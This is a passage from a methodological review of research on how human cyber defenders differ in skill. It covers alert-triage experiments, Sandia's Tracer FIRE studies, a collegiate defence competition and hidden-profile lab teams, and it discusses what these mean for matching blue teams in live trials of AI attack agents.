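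Cole argues that precise measurement of each person matters more in this kind of research than a large sample. Precise measurement reduces the noise in each person's score, but it can't show whether 16 people are typical. She also recommends repeating the study with more participants, which would be the best test of the claim. That study would need to apply her equation, with its original weights, to people whose data weren't used to produce it.

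Burgoyne et al. (2025) found that, in military training, measures of attention control explained 9.1% of the variance in student air traffic controllers' academic performance beyond what the other measures explained, and 11.8% in one group of naval flight students. In another group, student naval aviators, they added little and the effect was not significant. These figures are for course results in other occupations, and they exclude any variance that attention shares with the other tests, so attention alone could explain somewhat more. Even so, they make 10% a more plausible expectation than 60%.

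### What the accuracy score measured

Even a reliable prediction of Cole's accuracy score would be of limited use in a live trial, because dismissing every alert would earn 95%, much as it would earn a high score in Cry Wolf's 86% group. One of Cole's participants apparently did dismiss every alert. The published totals imply that the only person who raised no false alarms also missed both attacks, and nobody had a higher accuracy score.

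Twelve of the others caught both attacks and three caught one. In the correlations below, the measures that predicted accuracy did not predict who caught the attacks.

| Cognitive measure | Correlation with accuracy | With false-alarm rate | With hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orienting score | −0.65 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Response time when switching | −0.62 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| Alerting score | 0.23 | −0.27 | −0.73 |
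| Digit span, backwards | −0.20 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

People with low orienting scores and fast switching raised fewer false alarms, but they were no better at catching attacks. They may have been better at telling attacks from harmless events, or just less willing to call anything a threat. Cole couldn't measure these separately because there were too few attacks. The hit-rate correlations depend on the four people who missed an attack, especially the one who missed both, so they aren't a sound basis for choosing defenders either.

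Cole proposes adding attention and flexibility to the NICE framework, a US catalogue of the knowledge and skills that cyber jobs require, and using them in recruitment. An ordinary SOC would benefit from fewer false alarms, but a trial organiser who chose defenders by tests of these traits might end up with a blue team that dismisses more alerts. That would make an AI attack agent look stronger on any measure based on missed attacks.

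### General knowledge and knowledge of the network

*Effects of cyber security knowledge on attack detection* (Ben-Asher and Gonzalez, 2015) compared people with and without knowledge of cyber security. Participants watched a sequence of events in a simplified intrusion detection system, judged which were malicious, and decided whether the network was under attack. Those with more knowledge recognised more of the malicious events and flagged fewer harmless ones, so their better detection was not simply due to a greater readiness to flag events.

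Knowing the network mattered more for the overall decision. According to Cole's summary, novices also declared an attack sooner and on less evidence. In a live trial, a novice team could therefore have a shorter time to detection than an expert team, especially if the organisers don't count false declarations. Experts who wait for more evidence might, however, be less likely to shut down a healthy server.

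A later study with a similar aim, *Comparing the influence of cybersecurity knowledge on attack detection* (Saeed, 2024), concludes that knowledge improves detection and reduces false alarms. But its two groups judged different scenarios in different settings, which makes their results hard to compare. The 35 students, from Al Neelain University in Sudan, judged ten scenarios in a university laboratory, including phishing, malware and denial-of-service attacks. The 40 security professionals, recruited from online networks and emergency response teams, judged three other scenarios online, involving advanced persistent threats (long, stealthy intrusions) and previously unknown vulnerabilities.

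Any gap between the two groups reflects the difference in scenarios as well as the difference in skill. In *Human Factors in Webserver Log File Analysis*, 65 IT professionals and novices examined excerpts from six log files, and their accuracy and the time they took varied significantly with the type of attack. The comparison would therefore understate the advantage of Saeed's professionals if their scenarios were harder, and overstate it if their scenarios were easier to recognise. Working online may also have let the professionals look things up.

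Three scenarios are too few to measure an individual's skill, because someone guessing at random whether each network was under attack would get all three right one time in eight. A cleaner design would give both groups the same scenarios in the same setting, or divide a common pool so that each scenario reached equal numbers of students and professionals. A live trial would have the same confounding problem if one agent attacked novices on one network and another attacked professionals on a different one.

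### Experience in the Tracer FIRE exercises

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, has studied experience in a more realistic setting. Its Tracer FIRE exercises combine lectures with a multi-day competition in which teams investigate an attack on a fictional organisation. Teams solve puzzles for points, such as finding which archive file on a flash drive has altered dates, and work out who attacked and why. No one is attacking while they work, so the exercises test forensic investigation rather than live defence.

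*Measuring Human Performance within Computer Security Incident Response Teams* (McClain, Silva et al., 2015) reports data from 26 participants at two events. Participants rated their experience with six forensic topics and eight software tools on a scale from 0 (none) to 6 (more than three years). Most averages were around 1 (a month or less), but network analysis and Wireshark, a program for examining network traffic, averaged slightly above 3.

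Participants' total experience, summed over the 14 ratings, was not correlated with the points they earned (r = −0.007), but their highest single rating was (r = 0.50). People with substantial experience in at least one area also submitted their first answer sooner. Someone with three years in network analysis and no other experience would have a low total but a high maximum. A team can give such a specialist the puzzles that suit them, so breadth may matter less in a team exercise than it would for an analyst working alone.

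However, only 12 of the 26 participants submitted any answers. Teams solved puzzles together, and the system gave the points to whoever entered the answer, so the correlation of 0.50 partly reflects who typed the answers. Even without this problem, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation among 26 people runs from about 0.14 to 0.74.

McClain and colleagues then used stepwise regression, which adds or drops predictors according to how much they improve the fit, on the 14 ratings. The final model kept three ratings and accounted for 73% of the variance in points. This figure has the same weakness as Cole's 60%, since 14 unrelated predictors would on average account for 56% of the variance among 26 people. After adjusting for the other two ratings, more experience in reverse engineering binary files was associated with fewer points, which is more likely due to chance than to the skill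 doing harm.

Experience with Wireshark, the model's strongest predictor, is harder to dismiss because its t-statistic was 6.7, far beyond what picking the best of 14 noise variables would normally produce. A few high scorers could still have produced this result, because more than half the participants scored no points. But the result fits Ben-Asher and Gonzalez's finding that specific knowledge matters more than general expertise. Organisers would probably learn more by asking defenders how long they have used the range's tools than by asking how long they have worked in security.

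An earlier Sandia study, *Factors Impacting Performance in Competitive Cyber Exercises* (Silva, McClain and colleagues, 2014), looked at the behaviour of 11 security professionals during an exercise. They submitted about 29 answers each on average and got 25% of them right. Individual success rates had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. If all 11 had submitted 29 answers with the same chance of success, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about eight points. The participants therefore probably differed in their chance of success, although help from teammates could account for some of the difference.

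Participants who spent longer on each submission had higher success rates (r = 0.64). Those who made more use of general-purpose software, such as spreadsheets and scripting tools, submitted more correct answers (r = 0.81), while those who switched between tools more often submitted more incorrect ones (r = 0.88). These correlations are large, but the last two compare counts with counts, and someone who was active for longer would use more tools, switch more often and submit more answers, both correct and incorrect. All three also rely on behaviour during the trial, which organisers can't know beforehand.

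Cole cites this line of research as evidence that experts use more tools, and gives a correlation of 0.565 between experience and the use of specific tools. In McClain and colleagues' report, 0.565 is the correlation between experience and use of the Chrome web browser. The number of different tools a participant used had no significant relationship with experience, but it did predict points (r = 0.49).

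Sandia's comparison of novices with experts is weaker than its title suggests. For *Measuring Expert and Novice Performance within Computer Security Incident Response Teams*, Silva, Emmanuel and colleagues (2015) gathered data from professionals at one event and student interns at another. Eye tracking and brain recordings were available only at the students' event, where twelve students agreed to them. The students looked for answers in screenshots of security tools and took about three times as long to find the right part of the screen as the expert reference, which was the path one specialist expected an expert's eyes to follow. Professionals were not measured on this task, and irrelevant text might have distracted them too.

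Recent training, as well as experience, may affect performance. Silva and colleagues describe an earlier Tracer FIRE study in which teams taught about attackers' tactics did better in the competition than teams taught procedures for using security software. Two blue teams with the same years of service could therefore perform differently because of their training, which a questionnaire about experience would not measure.

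### Years, certificates and military tests

Cole recorded each participant's years of IDS experience and could have used them to test how well years in the job predict performance, but her correlation table leaves them out. The Sandia ratings are the nearest substitute, but their highest category is "more than three years", which groups an analyst with four years' experience with one who has twenty. A correlation of zero among people who mostly had a month or less of experience in each area is weak evidence about whether analysts with ten years' experience perform better than those with five.

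None of these studies reports a correlation between certificates and performance. The Sandia questionnaire asked about time spent on topics and tools, and Saeed used a knowledge questionnaire. A certificate shows that its holder once knew enough to pass an exam. It doesn't distinguish a narrow pass from an excellent one, and the knowledge may now be outdated. If all the candidates hold the same certificate, it can't help predict which of them will do better.

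*Predictors of Cyber Performance* (Uhl, Burbelo and colleagues, 2020) indirectly supports testing current knowledge instead. It examined domain knowledge, vocational interests, cognitive aptitude and personality as predictors of supervisors' ratings in US military cyber operations. Domain knowledge and interest in physical activities were the strongest predictors. The published abstract ranks the predictors but doesn't give their correlations. The result for physical activities suggests caution about the ratings, because supervisors may have been judging how well people fitted into a military unit as well as how well they did the technical work.

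Another limitation of military aptitude tests is that researchers often check them against training results. *Technical Report on Cross-Validation of AFOQT Form S for Cyberspace Operations* (Manley, 2014) compares scores on the Air Force Officer Qualifying Test with officers' final grades in cyber training. The comparison can help the Air Force decide whom to train, but it doesn't measure whether scores correlate with performance on the job or in an exercise. Good grades depend partly on studying and taking examinations well, and students may earn them without ever having to decide whether to disconnect a server.

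DTAC's *Validity Evidence Supporting the Uses of ASVAB Scores* (2026), a note about the US military's enlistment test, states that validity evidence supports a particular use of a test's scores rather than the test itself. An organiser who borrows an aptitude test from military selection would therefore need new evidence that it predicts how well people detect and stop intrusions.

Selection also makes such evidence hard to interpret. If the Air Force admits only candidates with high scores, the scores of officers in training vary less than those of all applicants, which weakens the correlation with later performance. A test that correlates weakly with performance among selected officers could therefore still be useful for volunteers of mixed ability. But for a blue team whose members have all passed the same selection, the weaker correlation is the relevant one.

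### AI assistants and the gap between analysts

Blue teams may have their own AI assistants, which could change how much individual skill matters. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) had participants judge a sequence of alerts in a simulated SOC with recommendations from an AI triage tool. Some recommendations were misleading. The participants were familiar with technical systems, but not all were professional analysts.

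Some participants relied on the tool more and more, deciding faster and disagreeing with it less often. Others distrusted it after an early error and kept checking and overriding its recommendations, even when it later performed well. Both groups tended to keep these habits once they had formed. Participants were also more likely to accept recommendations that were confidently worded, whether or not the evidence was stronger.

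The effect of early errors is less certain than the description suggests. The paper states that all participants saw the same alerts in the same order with the same system behaviour, yet it compares participants who received an early misleading recommendation with those who did not. Perhaps only some of them noticed the error. If so, those who later overrode the tool may have been more careful from the start, and the early error may not have caused their distrust.

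Malamas and Koutras did not compare weak analysts with strong ones, or analysts who had the tool with analysts who didn't, so their experiment can't show whether AI assistance narrows the skill gap. A hypothetical example shows how assistance could either narrow or widen it. Suppose a weak analyst recognises 50% of attacks alone, a strong one 90%, and the tool 80%. If both analysts accept every recommendation, the gap disappears, but the strong analyst does worse than before. If the strong analyst accepts the tool's help only on attacks they would have missed, and the weak one distrusts it and works alone, the gap grows.

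A narrower gap between defenders wouldn't necessarily make a trial more informative. Defenders who accept everything the tool recommends will all miss the same attacks. Their scores will be close together, but an agent that evades the tool will beat them all, and recruiting more defenders won't correct for this. The trial would mainly compare the agent with the tool.

Organisers who allow AI assistants should at least give every team the same practice with them, including the same early mistakes. They should also screen defenders with the assistant switched on, because someone who does well alone may do badly with a tool they trust too much. The alert-judging experiments can't show this because they didn't include AI assistance.

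### How much variation screening would remove

Organisers can use a screening score to pair similar defenders and assign one of each pair to each attack agent, or to adjust the results statistically for differences in score. In either case, a predictor that correlates with performance at r removes at most r² of the variance. The standard deviation falls by a smaller proportion because it is the square root of the variance.

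The table applies this to the Cry Wolf experiment, where sensitivity had an underlying standard deviation of 17 percentage points. The last column gives the average difference between two defenders with the same screening score, assuming performance follows a bell curve.

| Correlation between screening score and performance | Variance removed | Variance left | Standard deviation left | Average difference between two defenders |
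|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 17 points | 19 points |
| 0.3 | 9% | 91% | 16 points | 18 points |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% | 15 points | 17 points |
| 0.7 | 49% | 51% | 12 points | 14 points |
| 0.78 (Cole's model at face value) | 60% | 40% | 11 points | 12 points |

A predictor with r = 0.5 would be good by the standards of personnel selection. Yet two defenders with identical scores on it would still differ in sensitivity by 17 percentage points on average, compared with 19 for two chosen at random. Even if Cole's 60% were correct and applied to sensitivity, the average difference would be 12 points.

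Recruiting only people with high scores removes less variance than matching does. If r = 0.5 and the organisers take the top half of candidates, 84% of the variance remains. Taking the top quarter leaves 81%. Selection also raises the blue team's average level, by 0.4 standard deviations for the top half and 0.6 for the top quarter, which suits a trial meant to test an agent against strong defenders.

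These percentages are shares of the total variance in results, including within-defender variance, which no screening test can predict. If half the variance in single runs came from stable differences between defenders, a perfect measure of stable skill would correlate with a single run at only 0.71. A test with r = 0.5 would remove half of the variance from stable differences.

Organisers also need to know r for their own task, and a small pilot can't estimate it precisely. If 16 defenders took both the screening test and a trial run, an observed correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with true values from about 0 to 0.8. With 100 defenders, the range would be about 0.34 to 0.63. Few live trials are likely to have 100 defenders, so it would make sense for several organisers to use the same screening test and pool their results.

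The best form for that test is probably a short sample of the work itself, done with the range's own tools and including enough real attacks to measure sensitivity and false alarms separately. It would also identify anyone who dismisses every alert. Questions about experience with those tools would be very easy to add, and pooled results would show whether the answers improve the prediction.

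## Student teams under live attack at a collegiate competition

Most of the studies so far scored people individually, with no active attacker. At the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an annual US contest, student teams run a fictional company's network while professional hackers attack it. Stanford Applied Cyber's *Cyber Defense* says each team has eight members and starts with the same network configuration, so differences in score can't come from the machines.

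Norbou Buchler's group at the US Army Research Laboratory studied the Mid-Atlantic regional round in 2016 and 2017. In the first year, the students wore sensors that recorded who met whom. In the second, the group replaced the sensors with a survey of skills and experience. *Cyber Teaming and Role Specialization in a Cyber Security Defense Competition* (Buchler, La Fleur and colleagues, 2018) compared the survey answers with the teams' scores.

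### The 2017 event

Eight teams competed for two days at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland. They took over running the network of We-B-Smart, a fictional company that makes software for internet-connected devices. Each team had to keep ten services running, and a script on the scoring server checked them periodically. The organisers also assigned "injects", which are ordinary business tasks with a deadline, such as writing a policy document or attending a meeting.

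The red team worked from a playbook of goals, each worth a set number of points. For example, a team lost 250 points if the red team copied a particular file from its mail server. A team could reduce the penalty with an incident report that described the attack, the damage and the repair plan, but a vague report did not reduce it. The company's "chief executive" provided a fifth score by ranking the team leaders on how coherently and promptly they dealt with requests.

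One member of the organising staff sat with each team and rated its teamwork at the end of each day. The rating form, the Observational Assessment of Teamwork, has 13 statements about how the team distributes tasks, holds discussions, communicates, collaborates and responds to its leader. The observer marks each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). After the competition, the students reported their years of experience and the skills and roles they had contributed.

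### How far apart the teams were

Buchler and colleagues published the scores as z-scores, which give each team's distance from the average in standard deviations. This puts five kinds of points on one scale but removes the absolute size of the differences between teams. For example, if the best team had kept its services up 99% of the time, the z-scores could look the same whether the worst team had managed 97% or 40%.

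The researchers grouped the teams by the skills their members reported in the survey. Two "novice" teams averaged 1.45 years of experience, and 33% of one team and 60% of the other said they were still in training. Two "proficient" teams averaged 3.2 years, with half their members in training. Three "expert" teams averaged 3.4 years and had few trainees or none. The eighth team is in none of the groups.

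The paper later treats these groups as low, middle and high performers, although it grouped the teams by skills, not scores. Based on the caption to the score chart, the teams seem to be numbered from lowest overall score to highest. If so, one of the three expert teams finished second from last, behind one of the novice teams.

Records of past winners give a rough idea of how much team performance varies. The University of Central Florida has won the Southeast regional nine times since 2013, according to UCF, and it beat nine other teams for the ninth title. If ten equally good teams had competed in each of 14 events, the most that could have taken place by 2026, a given university would have had about one chance in 800,000 of winning nine or more. The chance that any of a hundred universities competing across ten regions would do so is about one in 8,000.

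To win that often against nine equal rivals, a team would need an advantage of nearly twice the standard deviation of a team's score across events. This estimate is for an exceptional programme, so the typical gap between two teams is smaller. It also describes universities more than people, because the team changes as students graduate.

A shorter run of wins is much weaker evidence of skill. UVA Engineering reports that the University of Virginia won the Mid-Atlantic regional three years in a row. If eight equally skilled teams competed in each region, the chance of one team winning three given events in a row would be about 1 in 64, and the chance of at least one such run across ten regions would be 15%. According to an earlier university announcement, Virginia reached the national final five times in six years, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

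The attackers may account for some of the differences in team scores. The red team at the 2017 national final had 30 people, according to Texas Public Radio (2017). If different hackers attack different student teams, a team can lose points because it drew a stronger opponent. A shared playbook reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, since two attackers can pursue the same goal with unequal skill.

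Other exercises could provide the missing numbers. In *Traffic and log data captured during a cyber defense exercise*, Tovarňák, Špaček and Vykopal (2020) released records from Cyber Czech, a two-day exercise held in March 2019. Twenty people from Czech public bodies and critical infrastructure formed five blue teams of four, each with an identical network. They spent the first day learning and securing their networks. On the second day, the red team attacked for six hours on a fixed schedule.

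The organisers scored the teams on service availability, response to attacks and communication with simulated employees. The released files don't include these scores, but they do contain about 470,000 traffic records, nine million log entries and the attack schedule, and the addresses show which team each machine belonged to. A researcher could use this data to estimate how long each team took to block each attack. But the attackers could switch to a new address after a block, so a team that blocked them quickly may have had to do it more often.

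Five teams would still give only a rough estimate of how much team scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed one. With eight teams, the range is about 0.7 to 2.0 times.

### What went with a high score

Buchler and colleagues tested three team characteristics against four of the scores. Each coefficient in the table is how many standard deviations the score rises when the characteristic rises by one standard deviation. Each test had only one characteristic as a predictor, so the coefficient is also the correlation. The brackets give 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

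| | Keeping services running | Business tasks | Red-team score | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication and collaboration | 0.65 (−0.21 to 1.54) | 0.74 (−0.04 to 1.53) | −0.52 (−1.51 to 0.45) | 0.29 (−0.82 to 1.38) |
| Years of competition experience | 0.67 (−0.36 to 1.69) | 0.66 (−0.39 to 1.67) | −0.12 (−1.47 to 1.27) | 0.56 (−0.60 to 1.71) |
| Number of roles | 0.95 (0.52 to 1.40) | 0.81 (0.00 to 1.61) | −0.29 (−1.61 to 1.02) | 0.06 (−1.31 to 1.42) |

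The paper gives the lower limit for roles and services as −0.52, which must be a misprint. In the same table, less than 1% of the credible values for that coefficient are zero or below, and a limit of +0.52 would make the interval symmetrical around 0.95.

The researchers called a characteristic a strong predictor if less than 10% of the credible values fell on the wrong side of zero. If they were willing to accept an effect in either direction, pure noise would pass this test about 20% of the time, or two to three times in 12 tests. Six coefficients passed, all for services and business tasks. The three characteristics correlate with one another at between 0.52 and 0.79, so these six results are far from independent. They probably reflect a single pattern in which experienced, well-organised teams with a wide range of skills were better at running a company's IT.

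Only the link between roles and services would survive a strict correction for testing 12 relationships. A correlation of 0.95 among seven or eight teams has a p-value of about 0.001 or less. It is less clear what the number of roles measures. The result is better evidence for a wide range of skills than for Buchler and colleagues' interpretation, role specialisation, in which each member has a defined job. A team in which everybody does a bit of everything would also report many roles, and the paper describes the best teams as having "multiple overlapping roles". The students also filled in the survey after the competition, when a team that had kept everything running might have remembered covering more roles.

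The red-team column is hard to interpret. Buchler and colleagues take a high score to mean good defence, and infer that teams whose members interacted less defended better against the attackers. For that coefficient, 11.9% of the credible values had the opposite sign, so it fails to meet even their own 10% standard. Elsewhere, the paper uses "Red Team score" to mean the penalty a team receives for a successful attack. If the regressions used that penalty, the coefficient instead implies that teams that collaborated well lost fewer points.

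The researchers also entered all three characteristics into one regression for each score. For incident response, the coefficients were 1.22 for years of experience and −0.95 for the number of roles, and both intervals included zero. They concluded that good incident response takes a lot of experience and fewer roles, but the number of roles had almost no relationship with incident response when tested alone (0.06). Its coefficient is negative in the combined regression because experience and roles correlate at 0.79. When two predictors rise together and only one of them rises with the outcome, a regression typically gives the other a negative coefficient. A regression with only these two predictors, calculated from the published correlations, gives coefficients of about 1.4 and −1.0. The negative coefficient is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a team gave up some of its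 roles, and with so few teams, a single unusual one could change it.

A later study, using data from the national final and four regionals, suggests that the weak results for the red team may be due to the small sample. According to the summary in *CCTFv2* (Qolomany, Calay and colleagues, 2024), experience strongly predicted defence against the red team, service availability and performance on business tasks. Teams that had trained on simulations also did well on all three.

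### Leadership

The 2017 study has no coefficient for leadership because the observers' leadership ratings correlated at 0.95 with their ratings of communication and collaboration, and a regression couldn't separate the two effects. Leadership had a variance inflation factor of 21, meaning that its overlap with the other predictors made its coefficient's standard error about 4.6 times as large as it would have been with no overlap. After the researchers dropped leadership, the factor for communication and collaboration fell from 15 to 1.6.

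Teams with good leaders may communicate well, but a correlation of 0.95 could also mean that the observers formed one general impression and marked every statement to match. Each team had a single observer, so high ratings could reflect a generous observer rather than a good team. A large screen near the teams showed their service scores throughout the competition. Observers who saw that a team was winning might have rated its teamwork more highly, which would contribute to the correlation of 0.65 between collaboration and services.

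At the 2016 event, the best leadership style depended on the task. According to Buchler and colleagues' summary, teams with a consensus style scored better on business tasks, while those with a directive leader scored better on incident response. A team can take time to agree on a policy document, but during an intrusion someone may need to tell one person to save the logs and another to block an address.

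Leadership may also be a sign of skill rather than a separate cause of success. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) reports that informal leadership in capture-the-flag teams tended to go to members with the strongest record, and was shared more evenly where members had similar records. If the same happens at the Mid-Atlantic event, a team with a clear leader may do well because it has one excellent defender, and giving a weaker team a more assertive captain wouldn't help.

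### Teams that talked more

The 2016 study used infrared badges to measure how often and for how long team members met face to face, according to Defense One's *In cyber defense, sometimes communication is overrated* (2018). The article reports that more face-to-face contact strongly predicted worse results, while effective leadership and specialisation were associated with better ones.

The results for separate scores were more mixed. Teams with less face-to-face contact did better at keeping services running and at incident response, but teams with more contact did better on business tasks. Buchler and colleagues suggest that experienced teams needed to talk less because everyone knew the routine, and that business tasks required quick coordination.

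Problems during the competition could also cause team members to talk more. When a server goes down and nobody knows why, people gather around one screen. A team with three servers down will have more of these meetings and a lower service score than a team with none. The badges would then show a negative relationship between contact and performance even if the meetings helped. This explanation fits incident response too, because a team overwhelmed by attacks has more to discuss and less time to write complete reports.

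Timestamped badge readings could help separate the two explanations. If teammates talk more only after services fail, the failures are probably causing the talk. If teams that talk a lot in a quiet first hour go on to have more failures, too much talk becomes a more plausible cause. Even then, inexperience could cause both the talk and the failures. A stronger test would pick some teams at random and have their members work in separate rooms, but the universities chose their own members and the teams chose how to work.

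*Social Analytics of Team Interaction using Dynamic Complexity Heat Maps* (2020) cites a similar finding from outside cyber security. Avci and Aran found limited evidence that groups did better on a shared task when there was more silence and when their leader had scored well working alone. This may also be because capable groups have less to sort out. None of these studies measured what people said, and a short warning about a compromised server matters more than ten minutes of unrelated conversation. Laboratory experiments can control which facts each member has to pass on.

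### How well the scores agree

A team that is good at keeping services running isn't necessarily good at dealing with intrusions. The published correlations limit how closely the scores can agree, because the correlations among three variables constrain one another. If the number of roles has a correlation of a with one score and b with another, the correlation between the two scores must be within √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) of a × b.

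The correlation between roles and services is 0.95, so the limits are fairly narrow. The last column expresses the limits as the share of pairs of teams in which the team with the better service score also scores higher on the other measure, assuming the scores follow bell curves.

| Service score compared with | Possible correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Business tasks | 0.59 to 0.95 | 70% to 90% |
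| Incident response | −0.25 to 0.37 | 42% to 62% |
| Red-team score | −0.57 to 0.02 | 31% to 51% |

These limits apply only to the teams at this event, and rounding in the published figures could move them by a few hundredths. Teams ranked similarly on services and business tasks. Service scores are a poor guide to incident response, since two teams would come in the same order on both about half the time, or slightly more often at best. The meaning of the last row depends on whether a high red-team score is a penalty. If it is, the teams with the best services resisted the attackers at least as well as the others.

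The two scores were also associated with different skills. Teams with more system-level skills, such as managing servers and reading alert logs, had higher incident response scores and lower red-team scores. Teams with more network-level skills, which include team leadership and knowledge of the network's layout, showed the opposite pattern.

Some of this disagreement comes from the scoring rules. Disconnecting a server can stop a theft, but the team then loses points for every check the server misses. A team that keeps the attackers out has no intrusions to report, so it can get a poor incident-response score. Reports also require good writing under pressure, and a student who spots an intrusion in five minutes but leaves an address out of the report may get no credit.

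Service scores can reflect ordinary administration more than defence. At the 2017 Cyber Defense Exercise, an annual contest that the US National Security Agency runs for undergraduate institutions, availability scoring began at 2 p.m. on 10 April and the attacks began the next day, according to *CDX*. Teams could therefore gain or lose availability points before anyone had attacked them.

Organisers of a live trial of an AI attack agent should match blue teams on the outcome they plan to measure. Teams with equal uptime in a practice round could differ greatly in how quickly they detect and contain an intruder. If the trial then compares two agents on time to containment, matching teams on uptime will have removed little of the variation in containment time between teams.

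### From individual skill to a team's result

Team scores can vary less than individual scores because a strong member makes up for a weak one. In Cry Wolf, the standard deviation of sensitivity among individuals was 17 percentage points. If organisers assembled teams at random and a team's result were the average of its members' sensitivity, the standard deviation would shrink to 8.5 points for teams of four and 6 points for teams of eight.

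Real teams tend to put strong people with other strong people, because universities train their students together and the capture-the-flag teams described above recruit people for their past performance and for specialisms the team lacks. If the skills of teammates correlated at 0.3, the standard deviation for teams of eight would be 10.6 points, instead of 6 for teams formed at random.

In most defence work, a team's result also isn't the average of its members' performances. Suppose each member of a strong team has a 90% chance of doing their part correctly, and each member of a weak team a 70% chance, all independently. The gap between the teams then depends on how they organise the work.

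| How the work depends on the members | Strong team succeeds | Weak team succeeds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person does it alone | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Three people try and one success is enough | 99.9% | 97.3% | 2.6 points |
| Three people must each succeed in turn | 72.9% | 34.3% | 38.6 points |

The middle row fits a team in which three analysts read the same alerts and any of them can raise the alarm. The last row fits the email-server case, in which Marcus also needed Dave and Jane to act. Differences in skill among the same people would affect the results much more in the second arrangement than in the first, where they would barely show. The assumption of independence makes the middle row look better than it should, because analysts with the same training often miss the same attacks.

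Most of the scores at the Mid-Atlantic event probably combine these arrangements. If nobody on a team can run one of the ten services, the team can lose most of that service's points however good its other members are. This may be why the number of roles correlated so closely with the service score. Incident response depends more on every step succeeding, since someone has to notice the intrusion, reconstruct it and write a complete report. If so, the teams should have differed more on incident response than on services, but z-scores can't show this because they give every measure the same standard deviation.

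Larger teams don't necessarily reduce the spread. They have more people to read alerts, but also more handovers where a warning can get lost. *Recommendations for Model-Driven Paradigms for Integrated Approaches to Cyber Defense* (2017) summarises a computer simulation by Rajivan and colleagues in which some ways of collaborating led to better processing of intrusion alerts than others, and large teams performed worse. Simulated analysts follow whatever rules the programmer gives them, so this is weak evidence about real teams. It does suggest that organisers should keep team size the same for every attack agent they compare, rather than assume a bigger blue team will be stronger or more consistent.

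## Laboratory teams that must pool clues

The 2017 competition scores can't show whether a team missed an intrusion because nobody saw the evidence or because the person who saw it didn't mention it. In a laboratory, researchers can give each team member different evidence and count how often they mention it.

Research on teams that must pool clues is part of the study of *team cognition*, meaning how a team shares knowledge, divides attention and reaches a common picture of events. Nancy Cooke's group at Arizona State University holds that team cognition consists of what members do together, chiefly how they communicate, so researchers have to observe the team at work. Cooke, Champion and colleagues (2013) argue in *Cyber situation awareness and teamwork* that being aware of a complex network takes more than adding up what each analyst knows. Another view is that a team does well when its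 members understand the task and the situation in the same way, in which case trial organisers could learn most of what they need by questioning members one at a time.

### One attack divided among three analysts

Suppose an intruder breaks into a web server, uses a password found there to enter a file server, and sends files out through an office computer. A different analyst watches each machine. Each sees one odd event that looks isolated, and all three see a denial-of-service attack, which floods a machine with traffic. They can recognise the intrusion only by combining their three odd events, but the flood is the obvious thing to discuss.

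Psychologists call this arrangement a *hidden profile*. Stasser and Titus introduced it in 1985 with groups that had to choose the best of several options. Every member received some of the facts, but other facts went to only one member, and the group had to pool these to find the best option. Groups tended to discuss the facts everyone already had. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the solution than groups whose members all had full information.

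Rajivan (2014), in *Information Pooling Bias in Collaborative Cyber Forensics*, adapted the design to network defence. He gave each member of a three-person team eight short descriptions of attacks, with the type, time, method and machine addresses, and distributed them like this:

| | Analyst 1 | Analyst 2 | Analyst 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks known to all three | Shared 1 and 2 | Shared 1 and 2 | Shared 1 and 2 |
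| Attacks known to two | Shared 3 and 5 | Shared 3 and 4 | Shared 4 and 5 |
| Fragments of large attack A | A1 | A2 | A3 |
| Fragments of large attack B | B1 | B2 | B3 |
| Unrelated events | Two | Two | Two |

Thirty teams took part. Most members were students with little or no experience of cyber defence, and Rajivan trained them in networks, types of attack and how to link observations. They read their descriptions alone for 10 minutes, discussed them for 25, and then reported the large-scale attacks they had found. They knew that their descriptions differed and might be connected, and that they should leave out isolated events. They could keep their notes and descriptions while reporting, so forgetting was unlikely to explain a poor score.

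Each team did this twice, with a different scenario each time. Experimenters listened to the discussion and clicked a button whenever someone mentioned one of the descriptions. The main results are therefore counts of what people said and found, not their own accounts of how well they worked together.

### What the teams talked about

In teams without a special tool, 63.9% of mentions were about shared attacks and 16.9% were about fragments of the two large attacks, a ratio of 3.8 to 1. *Information pooling bias in collaborative security incident correlation* (2018), a journal article on an experiment with the same design and number of teams, reports that teams were three times more likely to discuss incidents that most members knew about. The two works appear to describe the same experiment, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

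Some of this imbalance reflects the mix of descriptions handed out rather than bias. Of the 24 descriptions, 12 concerned shared attacks, six were fragments and six were unrelated events. If every analyst had read out all eight of their descriptions once, shared attacks would have made up 50% of mentions and fragments 25%, a ratio of 2 to 1. The teams' actual ratio was nearly twice that.

The remaining 19% of mentions were of unrelated events. There were as many unrelated events as fragments, yet the teams mentioned the fragments, which they needed, slightly less often. They probably couldn't tell the two apart, because a fragment looks like an isolated event until somebody connects it with another.

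In the first mission, when every team worked from PowerPoint slides, teams that devoted more of their discussion to fragments detected more attacks (r = 0.38). With 30 teams, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.65. The causal direction is also unclear. Talking about fragments may help a team find the large attack, but a team that has just spotted a connection will talk about them more.

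Rajivan's analysis also measures pooling imperfectly, because it uses the share of the discussion that went to unique information. A team that mentions each fragment once and immediately sees the connection has pooled everything, even if it then spends twenty minutes discussing the flood. The meta-analysis found that decision quality depended more on how much of the unique information a group mentioned at all than on that share.

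He also built a computer simulation to explore whether the bias comes from how people search their memories. Simulated analysts who looked only near the information they had last used mentioned shared attacks 3.4 times as often as fragments, close to the human figure. But those who searched at random mentioned shared attacks 6.8 times as often, so a high ratio alone isn't evidence of a particular habit of thought. The simulation makes the memory explanation plausible, but people may also repeat shared facts because others confirm them.

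### Tools that changed the discussion

In the second mission, ten teams used slides again, ten used an ordinary wiki and ten used a visualisation Rajivan had designed. The visualisation showed each description as a card and drew lines between related cards. It faded cards the team had discussed for some time, and users could hide cards they had finished with.

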